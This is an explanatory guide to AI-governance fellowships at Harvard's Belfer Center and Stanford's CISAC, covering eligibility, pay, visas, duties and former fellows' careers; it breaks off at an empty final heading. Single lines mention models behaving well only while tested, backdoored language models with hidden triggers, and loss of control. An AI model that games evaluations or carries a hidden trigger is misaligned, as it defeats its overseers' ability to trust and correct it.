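# Belfer Center and CISAC fellowships as routes into AI governance

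## What are the Belfer Center and CISAC, and which of their fellowships suit AI researchers?

The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs at Harvard Kennedy School and the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) at Stanford University are research centers on security policy. Both began by working on the control of nuclear weapons, and both host outside researchers as fellows, usually for one academic year. Since the late 2010s, some of those fellows have worked on AI governance, which is research and practice on the laws, policies, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI.

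Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, founded the Belfer Center's forerunner in 1973. He had worked with Soviet scientists who shared his fear of nuclear escalation and, according to the Belfer Center's *Our History*, he saw that universities offered no courses on arms control. His program began in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Five years later, with a Ford Foundation grant, it became the first permanent research center of the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997*. It added programs on the environment and on science and technology policy in 1990, and took its present name in 1997 after a gift from Robert and Renée Belfer.

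CISAC grew out of the Vietnam War teach-ins at Stanford. John Lewis, a China scholar, Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist, and John Barton, a law professor, found that students knew little about how governments make security policy. In 1970 they started a course on arms control, and Stanford still teaches a version of it every winter. The center was founded in 1983 as the Center for International Security and Arms Control, and "Cooperation" replaced "Arms Control" in its name in 1998. A Carnegie Corporation grant in 1983 paid for mid-career scientists to come and work on security, and CISAC has hosted fellows ever since. It is part of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies and has always had two directors, one from the natural sciences and one from the social sciences. CISAC, in *About*, attributes this to a belief that security problems need people from different disciplines.

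That habit of pairing scientists with political scientists largely explains why nuclear scholars ended up working on AI. At Harvard, they came to AI through work on cyberattacks. Joseph Nye and Graham Allison, both former deans of the Harvard Kennedy School, launched a cybersecurity project at the Belfer Center. Michael Sulmeyer, who later directed it, had previously worked on arms control and on strategic stability between the United States, Russia and China, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Dr. Michael Sulmeyer*. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. By 2018 a postdoctoral fellow in the project had already published on AI, according to *Ben Buchanan*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At Stanford, work on nuclear weapons led directly to AI, because armed forces may put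 AI into the systems that command those weapons.

The centers' experience with nuclear weapons applies only partly to AI. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden and now a Kennedy School professor, says in Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026) that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. In CISAC's *Fellowship Spotlight*, Anna-Katharina Ferl, a CISAC fellow who studies autonomous weapons, considers traditional arms control almost impossible for AI because most AI has both civilian and military uses and spreads from civilian life into armies. She also thinks rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding treaty much less likely. If she is right, the centers' long experience with treaties is less useful for AI than their practice of getting engineers and officials to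 work on the same problem.

### The kinds of fellow

A predoctoral fellow is a doctoral student who spends the fellowship writing the dissertation. A postdoctoral fellow has a doctorate, usually earned within about the past five years, and holds a fixed-term research appointment. Most AI governance researchers who apply will fit one of these two categories.

Senior fellows are experienced officials, executives or scholars who usually receive the affiliation because of their earlier careers. The Belfer Center (2026) named Kevin Rudd, the former prime minister of Australia, among its new senior fellows for 2026–27. A visiting scholar is a guest researcher whose own employer usually pays. All four visiting scholars CISAC announced for the same year are lieutenant colonels. Two study AI, one focusing on the ethics of automated systems in the military and the other on how AI speeds up the global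 contest of narratives.

### Fellowships at the Belfer Center

The Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship is the Belfer fellowship closest to AI governance. The Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy hosts it. Meghan O'Sullivan, who directs the Belfer Center, leads the program with its director, J. Michael McQuade. Predoctoral and postdoctoral applicants propose their own subject. The Belfer Center's 2026–27 call, *Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship*, lists suggested areas that include technology's role in US–China competition, cooperation and rivalry in regulating technology, its effects on democracy, biological threats, AI, quantum science, and cyber questions.

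The fellowship covers more than AI. Of the six fellows in the first group, in 2024–25, only two had topics that the Belfer Center (2024) described in terms of AI: responsible development and use of AI systems, and AI-enhanced decisions in diplomacy. The others worked on space, biotechnology, national competitiveness and civil disobedience in cyberspace. The Belfer Center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities* lists the second group's subjects, which ranged from the funding of innovation to the geopolitics of small-scale AI systems. Fellows who work on AI also lead discussions in the center's *AI + X + G Initiative*, a student study group on AI governance that takes one field at a time, such as healthcare, finance or military competition.

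The International Security Program is older and broader. Stephen Walt is its faculty chair and Steven Miller its director. It takes predoctoral, postdoctoral and more experienced research fellows from political science, law, economics, the natural sciences and other fields. AI does not appear in the Belfer Center's *International Security Program Fellowship* call. Applicants propose their own projects, so an AI researcher can apply but has to explain how the project bears on war, deterrence or relations between states. The program also offers unpaid appointments that carry the affiliation.

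The Nova Fellowship, which the Belfer Center (2026) announced in April 2026, is instead for senior technologists and scientists from the private sector. O'Sullivan said the center needs people from companies in its community because companies now drive the technologies it studies. Nova fellows join the same emerging technology program part-time for three to ten months and choose their own project. According to the Belfer Center's *Nova Fellowship*, the result can be a policy paper, a primer, a set of recommendations or a workshop. The fellowship suits a research lead at an AI company who wants to spend part of a year on policy, rather than a doctoral student.

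The Belfer Center also has an AI and Data Center Fellowship, an energy policy post in its Environment and Natural Resources Program. The center's *Energy, Climate, and Technology Policy* describes the fellowship as covering how data centers affect the electricity grid, land, water and local communities.

### Fellowships at CISAC

For 2027–28 CISAC lists three fellowships on AI by name, and it considers each applicant for every fellowship for which it finds them eligible.

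The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence Fellowship concerns how the United States and its allies can compete with China in AI while managing the risks. The fellow works under Colin Kahl and Andrew Grotto. Kahl directs the Freeman Spogli Institute and is faculty director of its Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. Grotto is the program's director.

Kahl also oversees the fellowship on Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Stability and Military Competition. The fellow also works with Rose Gottemoeller and Herbert Lin of CISAC, and with Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming initiative at Stanford's Hoover Institution. According to CISAC's spring 2026 call, the researchers examine where AI could function in nuclear command and control, and build a dataset from which to generate scenarios for nuclear wargames. They also bring AI and nuclear experts together to gather opinions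 on when AI might strengthen or weaken deterrence, then use those opinions in a series of tabletop exercises. Candidates need experience with experiments or behavioral data and a sense of what AI can and cannot do, so the post suits an empirical social scientist more than a lawyer or policy generalist.

The third title, Artificial Intelligence and Laws of Armed Conflict, is new to the list, and CISAC names no supervisor for it. Tom Dannenbaum, a scholar of the laws of war, would be an obvious choice. CISAC announced his appointment in *Tom Dannenbaum, Expert on Laws of War, Joins Stanford Law School*, but has not said he is connected to the post.

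CISAC and the Carnegie Corporation jointly sponsor the general International Security Fellowship, which is open to predoctoral and postdoctoral researchers, junior faculty and professionals. Its description lists cybersecurity and the future of the internet, nuclear policy, biosecurity, civil conflict and global governance. It doesn't list AI, but CISAC includes AI and autonomous systems among the subjects open to its fellows in general. Engineers and natural scientists can also apply for a separate fellowship for projects that combine hard science with security policy.

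### One's own topic, or someone else's project

A project-specific fellowship is a post tied to research that the center has already defined, under named supervisors. CISAC's Geopolitics of AI post is one example. According to the call, speed is a strategic necessity because being first brings advantages, but the push to "go to market fast" conflicts with the need to "go to market safe". The project is about how the United States and its allies can do both, amid disputes over export controls and over countries' wish to control their own AI. The fellow may analyze how middle powers and emerging economies develop and adopt AI, assess policy tools for exporting trustworthy technology, and work out how legislatures, agencies or international bodies could put the ideas into effect. The fellow publishes in close collaboration with the program's faculty and researchers.

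Someone who takes this post knows from the start who will supervise the work and which debate it will enter. But the post is based on the premise that speed is a strategic necessity, so a researcher who doubts this, or who wants to study how the United States and China might agree to slow down, would be arguing against the premise of the job. The same researcher could take that question to the Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship or to either center's general security program without this conflict, but would then have to find a faculty member who cares about it. The open fellowships are better for people with a formed research agenda. The project posts suit those who have the skills and whose own questions are already close to CISAC's.

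### How the AI posts came and went

AI posts at both centers have tended to change names and hosts every few years. In 2022–23 the Belfer Center still offered a Cybersecurity Fellowship and a Technology and Public Purpose Fellowship. Ash Carter, a former secretary of defense, led the project behind the Technology and Public Purpose posts until his death, and the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose* now describes the project's work in the past tense. The center launched its emerging technology program in September 2024. Mao and Patel's *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology* reported it as the new dean's first major step towards more work on technology at the school.

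Stanford's AI posts began in partnership, with CISAC and the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) inviting applications for their first joint fellows in November 2018. The call, preserved as USC Viterbi's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) Policy Fellowship* (2018), covered regulation and governance, the effects of AI on society, and national or international security. One predoctoral and one postdoctoral fellow held the joint posts in 2019–20, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021). Two more predoctoral fellows arrived in 2022, one writing a dissertation on how technologies such as AI spread between states and the other on AI in American military command (Stanford HAI, 2022).

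Meanwhile the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group of faculty and students concerned with global catastrophes, had started advertising postdoctoral posts. Fellows pursued independent research on advanced AI, biological risks, nuclear risks or extreme climate change. The first posts, described in the initiative's *Postdoctoral Fellowships in Existential Risk*, were to start in September 2023 and last two years, with half the time spent teaching. A year later the teaching share had fallen to 30%, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Postdoc Opportunities* (2023), a notice from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S). The initiative's directors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, both have ties to CISAC, and Ferl held one of these posts as a CISAC fellow. For 2024–25 CISAC also shared a postdoctoral fellow with the Stanford Center for AI Safety. CISAC's fellowship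 program also accepted applications for the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Postdoctoral Fellowship*, a post on AI and human communication under Jeff Hancock.

By autumn 2025, CISAC still had no standing AI fellowship. Its main round for 2026–27 had five categories, none of them specific to AI. In spring 2026 it reopened applications for that year, with a June deadline, but only for the geopolitics and strategic stability posts. When it announced its 2026–27 fellows that summer, it did not name anyone as holding either post. CISAC is offering both again for 2027–28. It does not list the joint HAI posts or the existential risk posts for that year, although the existential risks initiative still funded student research in summer 2026 through CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*.

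Stanford's AI posts have narrowed since 2019, when a fellow could study almost any question about governing AI in a dedicated post. In 2026, the posts with AI in the title have set subjects, so researchers who want to choose their own question have to apply for the general fellowship. Anyone relying on a particular title should also check for extra calls for applications in the spring.

### Which risks the calls name

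Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a powerful AI system, appears in one current description, CISAC's Geopolitics of AI call. CISAC lists it there as an example of a new risk, and cybersecurity threats as an example of an old risk that AI makes worse. The strategic stability post concerns the danger that AI might upset nuclear deterrence. When the Belfer Center's emerging technology program opened, McQuade spoke of managing "extreme risks" from AI and other technologies. The call for fellows, however, refers only to addressing the risks of new technologies, and the specific examples it names are biological threats and cyber challenges. The Existential Risks Initiative was the most direct, treating advanced AI as a possible global catastrophe in its own right.

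None of the current descriptions mentions alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. They also don't raise the policy questions that follow from it, such as how a regulator could tell whether a model behaves well only because it is being tested, or what oversight a company should provide when its AI systems help build their successors. Applicants can still propose such work for the open fellowships, where they write their own proposals, and the first Technology and Geopolitics group included a fellow working on both technical and governance solutions for AI. But an applicant with an alignment question will have to explain to a panel of security scholars why it belongs to their field. Fellows in project-specific posts would probably have to do such work in their own time.

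### Who can supervise AI work now

The Harvard Kennedy School hired two professors of AI and policy in 2026, and one of them, Stephen Casper, is also on the Belfer Center's list of new faculty for 2026–27. Casper is a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards, AI incidents and governance. According to the Kennedy School, he took his doctorate at MIT, did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute and writes for the International AI Safety Report. He will teach courses on AI governance at the school. For a fellow who studies how models behave, he is the most relevant person at either center. However, the Belfer Center has not said that he will supervise fellows, and the leaders named in its fellowship calls are O'Sullivan, McQuade, Walt and Miller. An applicant who is counting on working with Casper should write to him before applying.

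Sullivan, also on the Belfer faculty, taught a course on AI and national security in spring 2026 and is the better match for work on export controls or relations with China. The center also has a project on AI as a tool of diplomacy, which it presents in *Computational Statecraft*.

CISAC assigns every fellow a faculty mentor, and the supervisors for the two AI posts described are already chosen. They hold positions in security policy, technology policy and wargaming, but none in computer science. They are well suited to supervising a study of deterrence or export controls. A fellow who needs someone to check their machine learning work will have to look elsewhere at Stanford, as the postdoctoral fellow shared with the Center for AI Safety did.

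## Who can get a fellowship, what does it pay and what must a fellow do?

Most of these fellowships are for people who have a doctorate or are well into one. Belfer's International Security Program and Nova Fellowship are the most open to other applicants. The table compares the rules in the latest detailed calls for applications, including the 2026–27 call for Technology and Geopolitics.

| | International Security Program (Belfer) | Technology and Geopolitics (Belfer) | CISAC fellowships | Nova (Belfer) |
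|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Doctorate or current doctoral study; professional experience can take its place | Doctorate or current doctoral study | Doctorate or current doctoral study; a law degree (JD) is enough for Geopolitics of AI | None specified |
| Stage of dissertation | General exams passed before the start, significant progress made | Same | Enrolled in a PhD program; no stage specified | Not relevant |
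| Years since doctorate | "Recent" for new PhDs, with no fixed limit | Five at most, in most cases | No limit from CISAC, but Stanford caps total postdoctoral time at five years | Not relevant |
| Citizenship | Any | Any | Any | No rule stated |
| Practitioners | Yes, from government, armed forces, international bodies and private research institutions | Call mentions "Fellows" and "Senior Fellows" but sets no eligibility terms for them | Occasionally; ask before applying | Yes, preferably senior people from companies |

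CISAC does not give predoctoral fellowships to master's graduates who don't plan to take a PhD, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. That matters in AI governance, where many people in think tanks, government and companies have no doctorate. CISAC occasionally has places for mid- and late-career professionals and for people with a final professional degree in law, medicine or business, but asks them to email first. Its two AI posts with published descriptions are postdoctoral. A lawyer with a JD can apply for the Geopolitics of AI post, but the ideal candidate for the strategic stability post has a PhD.

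The same master's graduate has a better chance at the International Security Program if they already work for a government or a research institution. The Belfer Center requires "appropriate professional experience" but does not define it, so someone two years into a first job may want to ask whether they qualify before spending weeks on an application. According to the Belfer Center's *Fellowship Types*, officials can't apply directly for its National Security and Recanati-Kaplan fellowships because their own agencies choose the fellows. A junior engineer with no doctorate who wants to move into policy doesn't fit any of these fellowships well.

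Doctoral students close to finishing can apply to CISAC as postdocs if they expect to have the degree before the fellowship starts, but CISAC can withdraw the offer if they don't have it by then. Those who will finish during the fellowship year should apply as predocs. Some CISAC fellowships let them switch to postdoctoral status if they meet all the requirements by December 1.

### Visas

Stanford brings in foreign postdocs on the J-1, a visa for exchange visitors, and says it rarely sponsors the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers. Someone finishing a doctorate in the United States on a student visa can instead work on that visa for up to 12 months after the degree, or up to 36 months in some scientific and technical fields.

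The J-1 visa limits a fellow's outside work. According to *J-1 Scholars*, a guide from Stanford's Bechtel International Center, J-1 scholars need written permission for any outside lecture or consulting. The center cannot approve consulting for more than four hours a week or for longer than two months. A CISAC fellow on a J-1 therefore can't keep a regular second job at a think tank or an AI company.

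Two federal rules also restrict what fellows on J-1 visas can do afterwards, at both Harvard and Stanford. A research scholar who completes a J-1 program cannot begin another in the same category for 24 months, although someone moving straight to a comparable university post can transfer the program. Some J-1 holders, including those with funding from their home government, must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or permanent residence.

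### Pay, benefits and rent

| Fellowship | Predoctoral | Postdoctoral | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Security Program, 2027–28 | $55,000 | $65,000 | Benefits for postdocs within five years of the PhD; full or partial refund of premiums for everyone else |
| Technology and Geopolitics, 2026–27 | Up to about $70,000 | Up to about $80,000 | No benefits for predocs |
| CISAC, estimated from Stanford's 2026–27 rates | About $58,500 a year | At least $79,056 a year | Stanford's student plan for predocs; health benefits for postdocs |

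The Technology and Geopolitics figures may have changed. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy* invited applications for 2027–28 but did not state the stipend.

CISAC doesn't publish amounts, but it explains how it sets them. Its predoctoral stipends are comparable to the Stanford Graduate Fellowship, which pays $58,500 for the four quarters of 2026–27, according to Stanford University's *SGF*. CISAC also pays predoctoral fellows' Stanford tuition. For postdocs, it considers experience and the university's minimum. Stanford set that minimum at $79,056 from September 2026 for someone with no research experience, rising to $81,053 for someone with five years. Stanford advises departments to budget for increases of 4.5% a year, which would bring the lowest rate to about $82,600 in 2027–28, but it guarantees no increase.

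Those are full-year rates, but CISAC fellowships last nine to eleven months. Ten months at the postdoctoral minimum comes to $65,880, almost what the International Security Program pays. Technology and Geopolitics offers up to $80,000 for ten months.

If the International Security Program spreads its $65,000 over a ten-month appointment, a new postdoc gets $6,500 a month before tax. Renting an average one-bedroom apartment alone in Cambridge would take 46% of that, based on the November 2026 rent of $2,965 in Rentometer's *Average Rent in Cambridge, MA* (2026). At CISAC, the Stanford minimum is $6,588 a month before tax. An average one-bedroom in Palo Alto would take 44% of that, based on the March rent of $2,872 in Rentometer's *Average Rent in Palo Alto, CA* (2026).

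Rents may well be higher than that. Apartments.com's *Rental Market Trends in Cambridge, MA* (2025) gives $3,356 for a one-bedroom, and its *Rental Market Trends in Palo Alto, CA* (2026) gives $3,026. The site repeats the common guideline that rent should take no more than 30% of income, and a single fellow on either salary would be far above it. Predocs are worse off, since the same Rentometer rents would take 54% of their income at the International Security Program and about 59% at CISAC. Most predocs without savings or a second income will need to share. CISAC does not provide housing. A fellow's pay may also stop after ten months, before a twelve-month lease ends.

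At Harvard, being "benefits-eligible" matters mostly for health insurance. It also brings cheaper gym membership and many of the public transport discounts, according to the Belfer Center's *Fellow's Portal*. Technology and Geopolitics predocs don't qualify, and the Belfer Center doesn't offer them the premium refund that the International Security Program gives, so they should check whether their home university's plan will cover them in Massachusetts.

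### Fellowships without pay

The International Security Program may offer unpaid (non-stipendiary) appointments, and Technology and Geopolitics may offer them to people who stay elsewhere. At CISAC, people who bring their own money go through the same application and compete in the same pool as everyone else.

The Nova Fellowship lists no stipend either. Going without one is manageable for someone whose company keeps paying them, but hard for a founder or researcher between jobs. The fellowship does provide a workstation, a student research assistant and possibly some help with travel costs.

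Foreigners without a stipend must prove they can support themselves. Stanford requires J-1 scholars to have at least $2,500 a month, plus $600 for a spouse and $300 for each child. The figure may be higher at Harvard, which recommends $45,000 a year plus $6,500 for each dependent, according to a notice from its Fairbank Center reposted by Military Hire.

### The application and the odds

Both centers require a CV, a research plan, a writing sample of up to about 50 pages and three letters of recommendation. Belfer's research plan is a statement of three to five pages. CISAC's is a prospectus of up to 1,500 words, excluding notes, with a 200-word abstract. Both centers require a transcript from predoctoral applicants, and CISAC also requires one from postdoctoral applicants.

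The plan should focus on the work the applicant would do during the fellowship. It can draw on the dissertation, but a plan for one article or two chapters is more believable than a plan for a whole field, because the fellowship lasts only nine or ten months. The writing sample shows whether the applicant can already do research and write it up. It can be a dissertation chapter or an unpublished white paper, but Belfer does not accept co-authored samples. Technical AI researchers, whose papers usually have several authors, may therefore need to write something alone well before the deadline.

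Neither center specifies what the recommendation letters should cover. If an offer depends on a doctoral student finishing on time, the dissertation adviser is the best person to say that they will. An applicant with an AI topic would also benefit from one letter by someone who can judge the technical side.

There are few places. CISAC offers about eight to ten fellowships a year, according to Cooper (2025), in *The Center for International Security and Cooperation at Stanford Seeking Applicants*. For 2026–27 it named five postdocs and four predocs, not counting four military visiting scholars. One of the postdocs had been there since 2025, so at most eight places went to newcomers, across subjects ranging from epidemics to India's nuclear history. The first Technology and Geopolitics group had six fellows. The calls for applications don't give the number of applicants, so they can't be used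 to calculate an acceptance rate.

### What the year demands

CISAC expects its fellows to be "fully present" and has a long list of duties:

- write a development plan in the first month and review it with a faculty mentor
- meet the mentor at least once a month
- attend the weekly research seminar, organize one panel and host one of the dinners with its speakers
- attend the Fellows' Policy Workshop, usually two or three times a month
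- complete several dissertation or book chapters, or at least one article for a peer-reviewed journal
- write an op-ed or other short media piece (a blog post doesn't count)
- write at least one policy document for a mock congressional testimony or a simulated meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions
- send in a short progress report every quarter

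CISAC may also pick a fellow to play a head of state in the winter simulation for its undergraduate security course. Fellows have seven or eight fixed appointments a month for the seminar, workshop and mentor meetings alone. Those in the AI posts also work on their project. In the strategic stability post, this may include cataloguing budget documents, running wargames and summarizing interviews with experts, according to CISAC.

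Belfer mostly leaves fellows to organize their own year. Predocs should work on their dissertations and ideally finish them, and postdocs should complete a book, monograph or other significant publication. Fellows also spend some time on joint work, and those in the International Security Program must live nearby for the whole fellowship. The center encourages all fellows to present their research and participate actively in seminars, according to the Belfer Center's *The Fellowship Experience*, but it sets no quota. Technology and Geopolitics fellows can agree with faculty to produce something other than a major publication, which could suit a researcher whose best work would be a method for testing models or a draft standard.

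CISAC's list gives fellows practice in the kinds of writing that officials read, which a new PhD from a political science or computer science department may never have done. Someone with half a dissertation left to write could easily find the list too much and would probably get more done at Belfer.

Nova fellows have lighter duties. They must spend at least 30% of their term in Cambridge, about four weeks of a three-month fellowship, and work with students while there. They must also produce one substantial piece of work. Harvard's rules on conflicts of interest, intellectual property and public disclosure apply to them, and an employee of an AI company should settle these points with their employer before applying.

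### The calendar

The ordinary rounds for 2027–28 have closed, Belfer's on December 1, 2026 and CISAC's on December 2. People who applied to Belfer on time have until December 15 to get their letters in, according to the Belfer Center's *Fellowships*. Nova takes applications on a rolling basis and is still open. Applicants must submit a CV, two statements of up to 500 words each, a proposed timetable and two references. CISAC could hold another late round for its AI posts, like the one that closed on June 8, 2026, but it has not promised one.

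Belfer's International Security Program will notify applicants by February 15, 2027, while CISAC notifies its applicants between mid-March and mid-April. A candidate offered the Belfer fellowship may therefore have to accept or decline it before hearing from CISAC, and can't defer it to the following year.

If Technology and Geopolitics keeps the dates of its last call, its fellows will start on September 1, 2027 and finish on June 30, 2028. They will need to start looking for their next job almost at once. If the centers repeat this year's timetable, applications for 2028–29 fellowships will open on October 1, 2027 and close at the start of December, three months after the fellows arrive. American universities also tend to advertise faculty jobs in political science and public policy in late summer and autumn. By December a CISAC fellow may have met their new mentor only three or four times,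 and the recommendation letters and writing samples in fellows' applications will mostly come from before the fellowship.

A few fellows avoid the problem. Rikio Inouye, one of CISAC's postdocs for 2026–27, came with an assistant professorship at Temple University already arranged. Most others spend part of the autumn of their fellowship year looking for a job. Both centers can renew a fellowship, but fellows can't count on it. Foreign fellows have the least flexibility. A J-1 scholar whose program ends on June 30, 2028, must leave the United States within 30 days unless a transfer or a new visa status is in place.

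## Where did AI-focused fellows go next?

Most of the AI fellows whose careers are known moved on to another research post, and none went straight from a fellowship into government. Ben Buchanan, probably the best-known former fellow in AI policy, worked at Georgetown University before joining the White House.

CISAC provides better evidence of where AI-focused fellows went next than the Belfer Center does, because it introduces its fellows each year with short biographies and descriptions of their research. The Belfer Center (2025) lists its research fellows by program, project or fellowship, and it did the same in 2026. Most of its programs cover much more than AI, so those lists don't show which fellows worked on it. AI-focused fellows can therefore be counted only at CISAC, and the evidence from Belfer is limited to individual careers.

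### Twelve AI fellows at CISAC

The sample consists of every predoctoral and postdoctoral fellow in CISAC's annual announcements from 2019–20 to 2025–26 who studied AI or held a joint post with HAI, Stanford's AI institute. It excludes visiting scholars, who usually have an employer to go back to, and fellows who used machine learning only as a research method.

Twelve people qualify as AI-focused fellows. Two started in 2019–20, three in 2020–21, one in 2021–22, three in 2022–23, two in 2023–24 and one in 2024–25. No new AI fellow started in 2025–26, when the only one listed at CISAC was Anna-Katharina Ferl, who was in her second year. At least nine of the twelve were doctoral students or had just finished a doctorate when they started, and none came from a job in government or at an AI company.

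The table follows six of them to their later jobs.

| Fellow | At CISAC | Before | First post found afterwards | Latest post found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeda Ahmed | 2019–20, predoctoral | Doctoral student, UC Berkeley | Postdoc, Princeton | Postdoc, UCLA |
| Colin Garvey | 2019–20, postdoctoral | Doctoral student, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Affiliate of HAI and CISAC | None found for 2026 |
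| Jeffrey Ding | 2020–22, predoctoral, then postdoctoral | Doctoral student, Oxford | George Washington University | George Washington University |
| Vael Gates | 2021–22, postdoctoral | Doctoral student, UC Berkeley | Founder of Arkose, a nonprofit | Left as head of a second nonprofit in August 2026 |
| Julie George | 2022–23, predoctoral | Doctoral student, Cornell | Postdoc, Belfer Center | Research fellow at a Georgetown think tank |
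| Ian Reynolds | 2022–23, predoctoral | Doctoral student, American University | Postdoc at a Washington think tank | AI policy manager, Hugging Face |

Three of the six took another fixed-term research post, one each at Princeton, Belfer and a think tank. One joined a university, one founded a nonprofit, and Garvey kept affiliations at Stanford that appear to be unsalaried. By 2026, two were at universities, one was at a think tank, one was at an AI company, and Gates was between jobs. None of the six was in government at either point.

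The other six are John Emery, Michelle Spektor, Dan Zimmer, Max Lamparth, Johanna Rodehau-Noack and Ferl. These counts exclude their later jobs, which could change the results. Six people are also too few for a reliable percentage. Even if one in three AI fellows went into government, there would be about a 9% chance that a random group of six included none of them.

A third of the sample stayed at CISAC for a second year, though one year is usual. Ding, Lamparth, Rodehau-Noack and Ferl each appear in two consecutive announcements.

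### Think tanks, a company and nonprofits

George's later work stayed close to her dissertation on how technologies such as AI spread between states. According to CISAC's page *Julie George*, she went on to a postdoc in Belfer's International Security Program. She is now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, which lists AI governance and military uses of AI among her subjects. She has also worked as a research contractor on OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' page *Julie George*.

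Reynolds, who wrote his dissertation on AI in American military command, next took a postdoc in the Futures Lab of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), according to CSIS's *Ian Reynolds*. He later became AI policy manager at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and is the only one of the six whose latest job is at an AI company. Stanford FSI's *Ian Reynolds* lists his subjects as digital security, AI and global conflict, and AI sovereignty, which concerns countries' control over the AI they depend on.

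Josh Goldstein falls outside the sample because his research at Stanford was on covert influence campaigns. He and Ding came to CISAC in the same year from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, according to the department's *Jeffrey Ding and Josh Goldstein join Stanford's security centre*. He was a predoctoral and then a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Internet Observatory from 2020 to 2022, according to Stanford FSI's *Josh A. Goldstein*. He then moved to CSET's CyberAI Project, where his work includes evaluating how people could misuse new technologies, according to CSET's *Josh A. Goldstein*. So a fellow can get an AI job at a think tank without having focused on AI during the fellowship.

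Gates moved furthest from academic research. They had a doctorate in neuroscience and, according to CISAC, planned to interview AI researchers about how they understood AI's risks. Gates then founded Arkose, which offered one-on-one calls to mid-career machine learning professionals interested in AI safety. When Gates handed over leadership, Arkose announced that Gates would join FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Gates became its head of content, according to FAR.AI's profile *Vael Gates*.

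In January 2026, Gates founded Humans in Control, which recruits volunteers to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American presidential election. It ultimately seeks a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Jon Warnow, an experienced organizer, took over as executive director on August 10, and Humans in Control wrote that Gates was looking for a role that suited them better. Of the six traced fellows, Gates has worked most directly on the danger of losing control of AI.

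Ahmed has stayed in universities and become a critic of the AI safety movement. She was a postdoc at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy before she went to UCLA, according to the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) at UC Santa Cruz. At CISAC she studied China's social credit system. Her interviews in China suggested that judges can blacklist people who break the law and miss their court dates, and that technology companies then restrict what those people can do on their services. This is narrower than the system many Americans believe exists, in which every citizen gets a morality score.

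Ahmed now studies how ideas about AI safety move from small research communities into newsrooms and policy. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she objects that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would outperform people at most tasks, gets far more money than work on the harms AI already causes. She and Gates disagree sharply about which risks deserve attention, though both were AI fellows at the same center within two years of each other.

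Garvey's career is the hardest to trace. He argued in his dissertation that more democratic control of AI was necessary to avert a catastrophe. According to his CV on the translators' site ProZ, he was affiliated with HAI and CISAC from 2020 and edited a double journal issue on discontent with AI in 2021. The Mainichi's *American Buddhist priest, sociologist working for regional revitalization in Japan* profiled him as a Zen priest and sociologist in Niigata Prefecture.

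### Ben Buchanan: from Belfer to the White House

Buchanan was the postdoc in Belfer's cybersecurity project who had published on AI by 2018. He then joined CSET at Georgetown, which studies what AI and other new technologies mean for security. He left for the White House, where he worked from 2021 to 2025, including as Special Advisor for AI. He has since joined Johns Hopkins University.

Buchanan worked in the White House during President Biden's term. Presidents fill many such posts when they take office, so openings follow elections rather than the academic year. A fellow who finishes midway through a president's term may need another job in the meantime. Buchanan had one at Georgetown, where he could keep working on the same subjects until a government post opened.

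Ding, George and Goldstein also worked at CSET, Ding before his fellowship and the other two afterwards. In this small group, at least as many people have worked on AI policy at CSET as in any one government department.

### Jeffrey Ding: from AI governance to a university post

Well before he came to Stanford, Ding worked on AI governance as a researcher at CSET and at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. He studied China's development of AI and the use of technical standards to govern it. He had come to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship.

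He was a predoctoral fellow at CISAC in 2020–21 and, after earning his doctorate, a postdoctoral fellow in 2021–22. He studied how technological change affects the rise and fall of great powers. According to CISAC, he examined past industrial revolutions to find the steps that connected a technical breakthrough to a shift in economic power, then asked what those cases implied for AI and a possible shift of power between the United States and China.

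Jeffrey Ding went from CISAC to George Washington University, as other fellows had before him. Fiona Cunningham joined its faculty in 2019, and Iris Malone had a post there arranged for 2020. Ding has also contributed to policy debate without taking a government job, by giving evidence to a congressional commission. His career is a more useful model for someone who wants to write books and articles that officials read than for someone who wants to draft rules inside an agency.

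### Max Lamparth: a technical AI safety researcher

Lamparth trained as a physicist. He looked for new particle interactions in the decay of neutrons and ran an experiment at the Institut Laue-Langevin in France. He had also done technical AI safety research on backdoored language models, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in their input. He finished his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in August 2023 and started at CISAC that autumn.

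There he studied large language models using interpretability methods, which are ways of working out what happens inside a model. In his second year he also worked on making models behave more ethically and resist misuse. He created a Stanford course, "CS120: Introduction to AI Safety", according to CISAC.

He did this with much support from outside CISAC, which shared his fellowship with the Center for AI Safety. CISAC named Clark Barrett of the computer science department as his collaborator in the first year, and Barrett, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards advised him in the second. His case shows that a technical researcher can do technical work as a CISAC fellow. However, he was also a fellow of the Existential Risks Initiative, and without its posts a similar researcher would have to find a comparable arrangement.

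### How often fellows went straight into government

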